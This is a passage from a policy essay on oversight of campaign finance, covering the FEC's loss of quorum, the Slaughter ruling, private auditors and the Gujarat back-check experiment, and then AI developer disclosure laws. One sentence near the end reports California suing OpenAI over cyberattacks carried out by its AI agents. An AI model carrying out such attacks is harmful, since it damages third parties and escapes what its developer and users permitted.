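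Doublet lists 13 countries where evaluators found too few staff and 19 where oversight often failed to go beyond what parties supplied. If a lack of staff were the main cause of formal checks, the two lists should largely overlap, though this is a crude test.

| | Number of countries | Oversight often limited to what parties supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators reported too few staff | 13 | 7 (54%) |
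| No such report | 26 | 12 (46%) |

The difference is tiny. Moving one country from one group to the other would change it noticeably, as would counting Montenegro, where a lack of resources was one of two possible explanations for the ministry's inaction. The lists are also poor data, because an evaluator who found that a body had no legal power to audit may not have counted its staff. The comparison suggests that many of these regulators would have gone on doing formal checks even with twice the staff, because their laws required nothing more or gave them no power to do more. It does not show that staffing is unimportant.

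California is a similar case. The governor's office says the Franchise Tax Board unit that audits lobbyists lost staff through attrition, and the state refused the board's request for 14 more. Yet the board completed hundreds of campaign audits in the same years that it completed five audits of lobbyists. With a fixed staff, it had evidently chosen to neglect the lobbyist audits. Steve Glazer, a former state senator who tried to transfer the audits to California's ethics agency, doubts that money would fix the problem, because in his view the tax agency does not care about the work. His own plan gives him an interest in saying so, but the difference in audit numbers supports him. By March 2026 the state had 22 audits of lobbying firms under way, without the extra funding.

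San Francisco provides the best evidence that resources matter. Vacancies slowed its audits before 2020, and after it filled its auditor posts it completed all 27 mandatory audits within about 14 months. But the commission was also making its audit procedures more efficient, so the improvement wasn't due to the new staff alone. The number of audits completed also doesn't measure how thorough they were.

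A legislature that funded new auditors could settle much of this by assigning them first to randomly chosen districts, then comparing how much unreported money was found there with how much was found elsewhere. The Brazilian government learned how audits affect corruption because it chose which municipalities to audit by lottery. No regulator described here has tested its staffing this way.

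## Independence from the people being checked

A regulator with enough auditors and strong legal powers can still achieve little if the politicians it checks can dismiss its members or stop its votes. "Independent" is too vague a word to test, but a reader can break it into five questions and answer most of them from the law and the regulator's own records:

- Who appoints the members, and who can remove them?
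- Who sets the budget?
- Who may open an audit or an investigation?
- How many votes does the regulator need in order to act?
- Who can withhold publication?

Independence alone doesn't produce substantive audits, as the French commission showed. Doublet names France, Ireland, Poland and the United Kingdom as countries whose oversight bodies GRECO considered independent. Two of these four, France and Poland, were among the 19 countries where checks were often limited to what the parties had supplied. The rate was about the same in the other countries, at 17 out of 35, though four countries are too few for a firm comparison.

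### How the US commission lost its quorum

The FEC has six seats. The president nominates the commissioners and the Senate confirms them, each for a single six-year term (Garrett 2025, *Federal Election Commission*). When a term ends, the commissioner may stay until a successor takes office. Congress originally let its own leaders fill four of the seats, but in 1976 the Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional.

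No party may hold more than three seats, and most important decisions need four votes, so neither party can act alone. The remaining powers are divided like this:

| Decision | Who controls it at the FEC |
|---|---|
| Appointing commissioners | The president and the Senate |
| Removing commissioners | The president, in practice |
| Setting the budget | Congress |
| Opening an investigation or audit | Four commissioners |
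| Imposing a penalty | Four commissioners |
| Publishing campaigns' reports | Staff, without a vote |

The president and almost every member of Congress have run for federal office, so the FEC receives reports from the people who choose its commissioners and set its budget.

All six seats on the Federal Election Commission were filled at the start of 2025. Sean Cooksey, a Republican, resigned in January to work for Vice President Vance. President Trump then removed the chair, Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat who had served since 2002. She told NPR (*The Federal Election Commission is down to 2 members*, 2025) that she had expected to be replaced, but not that the president would fire her and leave the seat empty. She considers the removal illegal. When the Republican Allen Dickerson left at the end of April, only three commissioners remained, one short of a quorum. If Weintraub had stayed, the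 commission could have kept voting until October, when another Republican, Trey Trainor, resigned.

The two remaining commissioners are both Democrats. An internal rule lets a depleted commission settle some administrative matters by majority vote, but not if the whole majority comes from one party. Garrett thinks this has now happened for the first time. If so, the two can't pass even a routine motion.

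Trump nominated two Republicans to the FEC in February 2026, but the Senate had not held a hearing on either by early October, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026). By December the vacancies had lasted 19 months, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026). The FEC's three earlier losses of quorum lasted six to nine months. If the Senate confirms both nominees, the commission will have exactly four members, and any one of them will be able to block a decision.

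### What continued and what stopped

Campaigns must still file their reports, and staff still review and publish them. According to the FEC chair's *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (Broussard, 2026), the agency's lawyers also still accept complaints and recommend what to do about them. But the commission can't open investigations or audits, impose fines, write rules or issue formal advice. In a notice to a federal court, it said it needs four votes even to defend itself in a lawsuit (FEC, 2025).

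The contrast is clear in FEC's *Status of Enforcement 3rd Qtr 2026* (2026), which covers financial years running from October to September:

| | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | October 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases received | 165 | 114 | 119 |
| Cases on which lawyers submitted a first report | 82 | 121 | 65 |
| Investigations opened | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cases closed | 134 | 154 | 0 |
| Civil penalties | $533,399 | $1,045,500 | $0 |

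Sixty-five first reports in nine months is a rate of about 87 a year, slightly above the total for 2023–24. The lawyers were working at a normal pace, but nobody could vote on their recommendations. By late July 2026, 157 of their reports were waiting for the commission, up from 82 the previous December.

CBS News reports that the FEC's backlog doubled in a year, from 154 cases to 307. In the 12 months before the FEC lost its quorum, it had closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in civil penalties. However, the FEC's *Status of Enforcement 4th Qtr 2025* (2025) gives 154 as the number of active cases at the end of September, when the full caseload was 190. The FEC had received 34 cases and closed one in the preceding three months, which implies that the full caseload was about 157 in mid-2025 and that the backlog did roughly double.

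Some of these cases will expire under the five-year limit on civil penalties. The number within 18 months of that limit rose from 46 in September 2025 to 95 in June 2026. One complaint arrived in August 2022. The lawyers submitted their report on it in June 2025, and a year later the case was still waiting for a vote. The alleged violation must have happened before the complaint, so the limit will probably pass by August 2027.

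A restored commission would need a long time to catch up. About 159 new cases arrive each year, and the commission closed 245 in 2021–22, its best recent year. At those rates the backlog would shrink by 86 cases a year and return to its mid-2025 level in about 21 months. If the commission closed only 180 a year, that would take about seven years. The FEC has recovered from a larger backlog before. Mondaq's *Federal Election Commission Loses Quorum* mentions 388 pending matters when the commission lost its quorum on an earlier occasion. The commission could also dismiss old cases in bulk, which would clear the backlog without establishing whether anyone had broken the law.

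### Why the FEC case is good evidence

It is usually hard to say why one regulator audits more thoroughly than another, because they differ in their laws, staff and budgets as well as their independence. At the FEC, the work that needed four votes stopped while the work that staff could do alone continued, and the law and the filing duties stayed the same. The FEC's staff had been shrinking for years, but a staff shortage would have slowed all its work, including the reviews and recommendations. The case therefore comes close to isolating the effect of decision-making power.

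Some formal enforcement stopped along with the substantive audits, because fines for late or missing reports also need votes. The FEC closed 108 such cases in 2024–25, with penalties of about $468,000, but none in the last three months of 2025 (FEC, 2026). A regulator without decision-makers can therefore notice that a report is late but cannot fine the filer.

The FEC was also doing little investigative work before it lost its quorum. It opened 31 investigations in 2018–19, four in 2023–24 and none in 2024–25, even though it had a quorum for seven months of that last year. A quorum makes substantive work possible, but the members must also want to do it.

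Nobody knows how much more cheating the vacancies have caused, because the audits that might measure it have stopped. Adav Noti, a former FEC lawyer, told CBS News that he sees more "boundary-pushing" than usual. He now runs a campaign group that files complaints with the commission, so he is well placed to notice but not neutral. Candidates who want to obey the law also can't get the commission's opinion on what it allows. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman, asked whether she could use campaign funds to pay for childcare during votes and hearings, and an official replied that the commission could not issue an opinion.

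The stalled complaints involve both parties. One, from Noti's group, alleges that Trump illegally controls MAGA Inc., a fundraising group that supports Republican candidates. MAGA Inc. denies any impropriety. Another accuses the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of misusing campaign money. A president who is the subject of a complaint was able to remove a commissioner, and senators whose campaigns file with the FEC have been able to leave her seat vacant. This doesn't prove that anyone left the seats empty to avoid scrutiny. The Justice Department can still prosecute crimes, though it also answers to the president.

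### The Slaughter ruling

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court made it easier for presidents to remove members of independent agencies. The case, Trump v. Slaughter, concerned Rebecca Slaughter, whom Trump had removed from the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates competition and consumer protection. By law, a president could dismiss its members only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The court had upheld that protection in 1935, in Humphrey's Executor v. United States, but in Slaughter it overruled that decision by six votes to three, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

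The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, and that an agency uses that power when it makes binding rules, decides cases or sues private parties. It concluded that the president must be able to remove the people who run such an agency. The three dissenting judges replied that the Constitution does not mention removal, and that the ruling upsets more than a century of practice.

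The court decided only the Federal Trade Commission's case, and on the same day it upheld protections for governors of the Federal Reserve. But the court's reasoning seems to cover the FEC, because the FEC also makes rules and goes to court.

Within two weeks, Trump had dismissed the two Democrats on the Election Assistance Commission, which certifies voting systems and maintains the federal voter registration form. The remaining Republican resigned, leaving all four seats empty. A White House official cited the Slaughter ruling as authority, according to NHPR's *President Trump cleans house at the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission* (2026). The dismissals followed a dispute over Trump's 2025 order that the commission require proof of citizenship on the registration form. Judges had blocked that order. The commission had often lacked a quorum before, though the way it lost one this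 time was more unusual.

Removal at will also weakens rules on party balance. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces workplace civil rights, should have five members, at most three of them from the president's party. Trump fired two of its Democrats, and a third, Kalpana Kotagal, remains. *A lone voice of dissent against Trump's agenda* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that a pending nomination could give Republicans three seats, enough for a quorum. Democrats fear that Trump would then dismiss Kotagal. A commission of three Republicans would still comply with the party limit, which does not require members from another party.

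The strength of such a rule depends on whether one party can hold enough seats to supply the votes the agency needs. At the FEC, a party may hold only three seats and decisions need four votes, so a president who removed every opponent would leave a commission that could not act. He could use dismissals to stop the FEC, but not so easily to direct it against his rivals. The rule has a loophole, because a nominal independent doesn't count towards either party's three seats. Steven Walther, a former commissioner, described himself as independent but often voted with the Democrats.

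### Parliaments and cabinets that supervise themselves

In Belgium, GRECO's evaluators found that the parties were checking themselves. The federal control commission consisted of ten members from each chamber of parliament, and the two Speakers chaired it. GRECO asked for a body as independent of the parties as possible. When a commission includes several parties, rivals can expose each other, but they all benefit from reading the shared rules leniently.

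In Greece, six members of parliament sat with three judges, so the politicians could outvote the judges. Lithuania's electoral commissioners were not members of parliament, but parliament could dismiss them individually, and the party that had nominated a commissioner could start the vote. A commissioner who found a problem in that party's accounts might therefore lose the job.

Latvia's anti-corruption bureau, KNAB, answered to the cabinet, so in effect, Doublet says, it had to supervise its supervisors. If Dana Holt won her race and her city's regulator answered to the mayor, the official who discovered her billboards would have to report them to her. These evaluations date from 2011 or earlier. KNAB's discovery of undisclosed spending after the 2018 election suggests that a regulator can sometimes do substantive work despite an awkward design.

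Publication can also depend on people who should not control it. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, parties gave the election commission their donors' names but didn't have to publish them, and the commission released only a summary, so outsiders could not check the full list against what they knew. The FEC's public database, by contrast, has kept working without any commissioners' votes.

### Audit offices that depend on parliament

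National audit offices seem like a solution because they are already independent of the government. Thirteen of the EU's 27 countries gave theirs some role in overseeing party money, according to SIGMA, and five of those had a mandate broader than auditing financial statements.

SIGMA objects that an audit office depends on parliament, which approves its budget, appoints its head and assesses its performance. Members of parliament belong to the parties that the office audits. The office might treat those parties leniently to protect next year's budget. If it is strict, members might dismiss its reports on government spending as politically biased, which would damage its main work. These risks are greater if the office can also investigate or punish parties. Among EU audit offices, only Hungary's could impose fines.

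This argument rests on incentives, and SIGMA cites no audit office that softened a finding under pressure. Finland's office, one of the five with a broader mandate, did report the parties' undisclosed contributions, so an office can withstand this conflict of interest. SIGMA would involve audit offices only where parties get a significant share of their money from the state. A parliament could reduce the conflict further by fixing the office's budget for several years at a time, so that members could not cut it soon after an unwelcome report.

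### Poland's withheld subsidy

A regulator that can decide freely may still depend on others to carry out its decisions. Jouan-Stonestreet describes a dispute in Poland over the 2023 election campaign of Law and Justice, which had since gone into opposition. The National Electoral Commission concluded that the party had misused 3.6 million złoty, and it withheld about 10.8 million from the party's public subsidy.

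The party appealed to the Supreme Court and won. But the finance minister refused to pay, citing challenges by the government and the EU's Court of Justice to the legitimacy of the chamber that heard the case. The dispute continued as the 2025 presidential election approached.

Each side could claim to be defending the law, because Law and Justice had a court ruling and the minister had serious grounds for doubting the court. But the minister, a member of one party's government, was still deciding whether that party's main rival received campaign money. Judicial review protects parties from a biased regulator only if both sides accept the judges as legitimate.

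### The danger of an unaccountable regulator

A reasonable worry about making a regulator more independent is that an official who can open an audit during a campaign, demand a party's bank records and announce suspicions can damage that party without proving anything. If nobody can remove such an official, voters have no remedy. Texas Standard reports that Chief Justice Roberts made a general version of this argument in the Slaughter ruling, saying that officials who use the president's power must answer to him so that he can answer to the people.

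The argument is weaker for campaign money than for most subjects, because the president is also a candidate or the leader of a party. Voters can punish a president for shielding allies from audit only if they find out what the audits would have discovered. Still, a partisan regulator is a real danger. After Watergate, Congress wanted enforcement that neither party could control, and it achieved this by splitting the FEC evenly between the parties and requiring four votes to act. This design also allows deadlock, and lawyers disagree about whether a three-to-three vote means the conduct was lawful or leaves the question open.

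Legislators can keep this protection with fewer drawbacks by requiring cross-party votes only for the decisions that most need them. Penalties should require support from more than one party, but routine audits can open without it if a public lottery or published criteria select the committee. Investigations based on a complaint need an intermediate rule. Staff could open them automatically unless a cross-party majority voted to stop them, although many weak complaints might then take up the auditors' time.

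Jouan-Stonestreet also recommends fixed terms, transparent appointments, stable funding, court review and published reasons for decisions, including decisions not to investigate. Published reasons would be especially useful against bias, because a regulator that pursued one party's undeclared billboards and ignored another's would have to explain the difference in writing. Publishing an audit's findings together with the party's reply, by a fixed date and without a vote, would also make it harder to suppress a report or leak only part of it.

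In the United States, the Slaughter ruling probably means Congress cannot stop the president from removing a commissioner before a fixed term ends. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the court has never questioned general rules on how agencies must proceed, so Congress could probably still decide which actions need a vote. It could also suspend the five-year limit on cases whenever the FEC lacks a quorum. Under such rules, staff could have kept opening audits after May 2025, and the empty seats would have delayed penalties without letting cases expire.

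## Relying on private auditors

A regulator with too few auditors can rely on private ones. By November 2011, according to Doublet, most of the 39 countries that GRECO had examined required a private auditor to certify the accounts of parties or candidates. The party or candidate generally hires and pays the auditor, so the regulator gets a professional check of each return at little cost. Some regulators hire private firms themselves, as Portugal's five-person oversight body did.

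Pollution regulators use private auditors for similar reasons. India created a national system of private environmental auditors in 2025 to supplement public pollution boards that lack staff and infrastructure, according to ResponsibleUs' *New Environment Audit Rules 2025 Aim to Boost Transparency and Accountability*.

### What an auditor certifies

An auditor can certify the accounts, certify them with reservations, or refuse. IFES describes the aim of an audit as making sure that the reported figures are accurate, verifiable and in line with accounting standards. A clean certificate therefore usually doesn't mean that the donations were lawful or that nothing is missing. Whether a donor was a foreigner or gave too much is a question of election law, and the auditor may have no legal right to search the civil and tax registers needed to answer it. The auditor also works mainly from the client's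 own books, which may leave items out, so an honest accountant could have certified Dana Holt's return.

Reservations and refusals are more informative, because the auditor has risked losing a client by making them. IFES advises regulators to treat them as warnings when examining a return in depth. Regulators should still examine some returns with clean certificates, though. In some countries the oversight body does no checks of its own once a private auditor has certified the accounts. IFES objects that individual auditors then have to interpret complicated election rules they may never have studied, so they may interpret them differently.

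### What GRECO found

Several of the checks that GRECO criticised were only formal because the authority trusted a private auditor. Greece's Control Committee relied so heavily on chartered auditors from private firms that GRECO called its control pro forma. In the Netherlands, the interior ministry's audit service mainly checked whether parties had spent their state subsidies properly, and otherwise relied on auditors the parties had appointed. No body in Slovakia could investigate whether the audited statements reflected what parties had really raised and spent.

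Poland's private accountants lacked investigative skills. In France nobody could waive the auditors' duty of confidentiality, so an auditor who noticed something odd might have been unable to tell the national commission.

Many auditors were also close to the parties. In eight countries, including Germany, Norway and Turkey, the rules did not automatically bar party members from auditing party accounts. In the Czech Republic, two major parties shared one auditor. A party has less reason to attack its rival's accounts when the criticism would also discredit its own auditor. The shared auditor was not necessarily biased, however, and could even have compared what the two parties paid the same supplier.

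None of these findings, all from 2011 or earlier, shows how often private auditors approved false accounts. To measure that, somebody has to repeat the auditors' work independently, as researchers have done for industrial pollution.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants and reports to the state's pollution control board. The formal safeguards seemed strong. Each audit team needed degrees in four relevant fields, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

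*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the system worked in practice. Before the experiment, auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants that reported a payment paid about $480 on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about $800. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave most of them only a pro forma review.

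The researchers worked with the board to test a different system on all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat fee of about $900 that covered the work and a modest profit.
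3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the audit, and did not announce their visits.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

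Near the end of the second year the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors had received no warning that this might happen. This made it possible to compare what auditors reported with what was coming out of the pipes and chimneys:

| | Readings within the legal limit, per auditors | Readings within the limit, per back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
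| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of all readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. The old readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit. For soot and other airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the back-checks. Auditors who invented readings presumably chose ones that would pass without looking too good.

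In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary) lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. Nearly all of the difference was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Some of the overall effect comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and limiting the weight of the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

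The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution in water, shows how pollution could fall substantially without many more readings meeting the limit. Where plants discharged wastewater without further treatment, it averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30. One standard deviation was 203 milligrams, so a fall of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 61 milligrams. That would still leave the average plant at more than four times the limit.

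More accurate audits led to pollution cuts mostly at the dirtiest plants, probably because the board was most likely to act against them. The board imposed its harshest penalties (closure warnings and disconnection from utilities) in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the plant exceeded it by less than half.

### Why the four changes cannot be separated

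Every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment, back-checks and accuracy bonuses, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each one alone. They have some weaker evidence on the bonuses. Reported pollution at these plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else could have changed as well.

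They also argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor who is paid more but faces no back-checks can keep the money and go on inventing figures. If back-checks are the only change, auditors can still attract clients with a reputation for leniency. Random assignment alone fails if the fee is too low to cover the measurements. This reasoning is persuasive, and it counts against copying only the cheapest part.

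Two other limits matter for campaign money. First, about three plants in ten filed no audit report each year, and the dirtiest plants seem to have been especially likely not to file under the old system. Some of these plants had closed or were exempt, but better auditing cannot correct a report that nobody files. Second, the back-checkers repeated the auditors' measurements. Repeating measurements catches an auditor who lied or never visited the plant, but it would not find spending that a campaign kept out of its books.

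### Changing only who chooses

A reform in Italy comes closer to showing the effect of taking the choice of auditor away from the client. Every Italian municipality needs an auditor to review its budget and accounts. Mayors used to control the choice, but a 2011 law replaced it with a random draw. Each municipality switched when its current auditor's three-year term ended, between late 2012 and 2015. The national rules on auditors' pay stayed the same.

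*From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compares municipalities that switched early to randomly drawn auditors with those still waiting to switch. Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the municipality they audited and 57% got a second term. Afterwards, both figures were about 1% or lower. Municipalities with a randomly drawn auditor raised their net budget surplus by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mainly by collecting more property tax from a wider tax base without raising rates.

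The study measured the health of municipal finances, not how many false accounts auditors caught. Italian municipal auditors also advise on the budget, which campaign auditors don't do. The draw also ended reappointment, so auditors no longer had to please the mayor to keep the job. This seems to have contributed to the improvement, which was larger where the last auditor under the old system was in a first term and could hope for another.

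The reform also annoyed powerful people. In December 2019, large municipalities won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

### Designs a regulator can choose

Under Albania's Electoral Code, parties do not choose their own auditors. The election commission uses a competition to select a list of at least 20 licensed accountants with five years' recent practice. Within five days of the final result, it appoints one or more of them by lot to audit each party's campaign, according to International IDEA's *56. Which institution(s) is responsible for examining financial reports and/or investigating violations?*. An auditor may not audit the same party at two consecutive elections, and the public election budget must include money for the audits. The random assignment and public funding resemble the first two elements of the Gujarat package. But the article on auditors provides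 for neither back-checks nor accuracy bonuses, so Albanian auditors have less incentive than those in Gujarat to be thorough.

Lithuania's rules focus on what auditors examine. The election commission approves the auditors' terms of reference after consulting the national chamber of auditors. Because the commission can include questions about the legality of donations, the audit can cover more than an ordinary certificate does. The auditors work in the commission's own information system, where they can look up political advertising spending, information from the tax inspectorate and the donor checks described earlier. They report possible violations, and the commission makes the final decision.

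A regulator could combine the two designs by using a lottery and also writing better instructions. Periskopi's *CEC publishes audited annual financial reports of political parties for 2024* reports that Kosovo's election commission selects party auditors through open competition and publishes the audited accounts. It also reports that one of these audits found that the Democratic Party of Kosovo had used three municipal premises rent-free in 2024 without declaring them as donations. So private auditors can find undeclared gifts in kind, although a single case doesn't show that the selection method was the reason.

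To protect auditors from pressure, IFES recommends that the regulator either pay them directly or make parties change auditors regularly. The Gujarat evidence suggests that rotation is not an adequate substitute for direct payment. The old system there limited an auditor to three years at one plant, but false reports were still common. An auditor known for strictness will struggle to find the next client when clients choose the replacement.

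Paying auditors centrally does not have to cost the regulator money. Under rules Gujarat adopted in 2015, plants pay a fixed price for audits and software assigns the auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Plants therefore can't negotiate the price or choose a different auditor. The experiment paid auditors from a central pool, so it is only indirect evidence for this version.

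Repeating a sample of the audits is probably the most useful addition, because it puts auditors at greater risk than parties. If a regulator re-audits 5% of returns at random, a party with a false return has a 5% chance of being re-audited, but an accountant who has knowingly approved 15 false returns has a 1 − 0.95^15, or 54%, chance that at least one of them is in the sample. At Gujarat's rate of 20%, the chance would be 96%. The accountant could lose their licence, and with it every client, for certifying one false return. Repeat audits work much less well against an accountant who cheats for a single client, and not at all if the regulator never withdraws a licence.

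India's national rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random. When an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails if the official gives written reasons and a senior civil servant approves. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a commentary by two law students, objects that this reduces the audit to advice. A regulator needs the power to overrule a bad audit, or re-checking audits would have little point. But the rules don't require anyone to publish the audit reports, so an official could also overrule an accurate but unwelcome one without the public finding out.

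### The case for letting the client pay

The usual arrangement has real advantages. Private accountants have skills that a small regulator lacks. They can start while the campaign is still running, and an accountant who already knows the client's books works faster than someone new to them. They also answer to their profession, and an accountant who signs a false certificate may lose their licence or reputation, or be held liable in court.

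Most of these reasons support using private auditors but not letting the client choose and pay them, since the regulator can hire the same accountants. Random assignment doesn't have to cause long delays. In Italy, about a fifth of the auditors drawn first turned the job down, but everyone on the initial draw refused in fewer than 3% of municipalities.

A better argument is that auditors benefit from knowing the client. Duflo and colleagues accept that in complex fields it may be sensible to assign an auditor for several years. The Italian results on expertise are mixed. In small municipalities the gains came largely from newcomers who had never audited a municipality, though they had as much general accounting experience as the other auditors. Yet Vannutelli reports larger effects where auditors had more expertise, which suggests that a lottery can lose useful knowledge while removing bias.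 Italy addresses this by requiring more experience for larger municipalities and drawing only from auditors who have it.

Gujarat's auditors were certified specialists, but the threat of losing their certification did not keep them honest. A large accounting firm has more to lose than a small pollution auditor, and Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that a reputation for accuracy earned higher fees even in Gujarat. They also point out that recent American experience, in markets dominated by a few large firms, gives little reason to rely on reputation without oversight. There is no comparable experiment for party accounts, so the size of the problem is unknown. Still, a regulator that accepts client-paid certificates should at least re-audit some of them, which would be a modest expense and would show whether it needs to change anything else.

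### Questions for a delegated audit

Someone judging a delegated audit, whether of a party's accounts or by an outside assessor at an AI developer, can ask:

- Who chose the auditor? It also matters who can dismiss or reappoint the auditor, since the hope of another term can be as strong an influence as the first appointment.
- Who paid, and could the client change or withhold the fee? A fee well below the cost of doing the work is a sign that nobody did it.
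- What could the auditor see? The terms of reference should show whether the auditor had access to bank, tax and supplier records, or only to the client's file.
- Who can stop publication? If the client or an official can keep the report secret, the published reports may be a flattering selection. The auditor's duty of confidentiality should at least not apply to the regulator.
- Who re-checks the work? A regulator that repeats some audits should publish how many it repeated, how it chose them, how often the results differed and what happened to the auditors responsible.

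## What AI developers must disclose and who can check it

The EU and California require developers of large AI models to report on them. New York has passed a similar law, and in September 2026 several American companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. In each case, the developer gives the first account of what it has built.

### What developers must report

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their own products. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), every provider's basic duties include preparing technical documentation, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the potential for very widespread harm, must also test them for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report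 serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, on ai-act-law.eu, requires the notification to include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. The Commission therefore receives this evidence from developers who put their own models above the threshold, but not from a developer who calculates 9 × 10^24 FLOP, even if that figure is wrong.

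California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) summarises its duties. The law applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers must publish transparency reports and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

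Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks and, normally every three months, send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally. If a large developer fails to publish a required document or makes a materially false statement about its compliance, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

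New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, imposes duties similar to California's on frameworks and internal use. The main differences, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), are that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, requires them to register, and does not protect whistleblowers.

The thresholds apply to different companies. A company that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and offers it in the EU must notify the Commission, but SB 53 does not apply to it. A company with $200 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP must report incidents in California, but does not have to publish a framework or send the quarterly summaries.

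Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), training compute for leading models doubles about every six months, so more models cross the EU's threshold over time. More efficient algorithms have the opposite effect, because a developer can train a capable model without reaching the threshold.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. (*What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January 2027,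 so the companies may have to choose auditors before the standards are set.

### What the authorities can demand

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It may ask a provider for its technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*. A provider that ignores a request or gives an inaccurate or incomplete answer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Finland's audit office has no comparable way to make a candidate answer.

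Article 91 covers only the model's provider, so it does not entitle the Commission to records from the cloud company that rented out the chips. The Finnish office's powers have the same gap.

If the provider's answers are insufficient, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can evaluate the model. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* says the Commission may appoint independent experts to do this. An evaluation is the most substantive check in any of the four arrangements, because the office can observe what the model does instead of reading the developer's description. It is much less useful for checking a compute figure, because a model's behaviour reveals little about how many operations went into training it.

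Ansari examined the EU's compute threshold, a US reporting order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the UK's system of voluntary testing. All three relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves. Ansari found that none had an independent technical way to confirm that a figure was accurate, that a developer had disclosed every relevant training run, or that the developer had not split up work to avoid a threshold. The Commission's enforcement powers, which began after the paper appeared in April 2026, make it riskier to report a false figure but do not include such a technical check.

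California's powers are weaker. Kwon and Casper note that SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments but not the evaluation data behind them, and has no mechanism for independent verification. The attorney general could seek documents through a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue. In November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents (AI systems that act on their own), according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Those attacks were already public, so the case doesn't show that the state can find a false statement in a filing.

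### Expertise and independence

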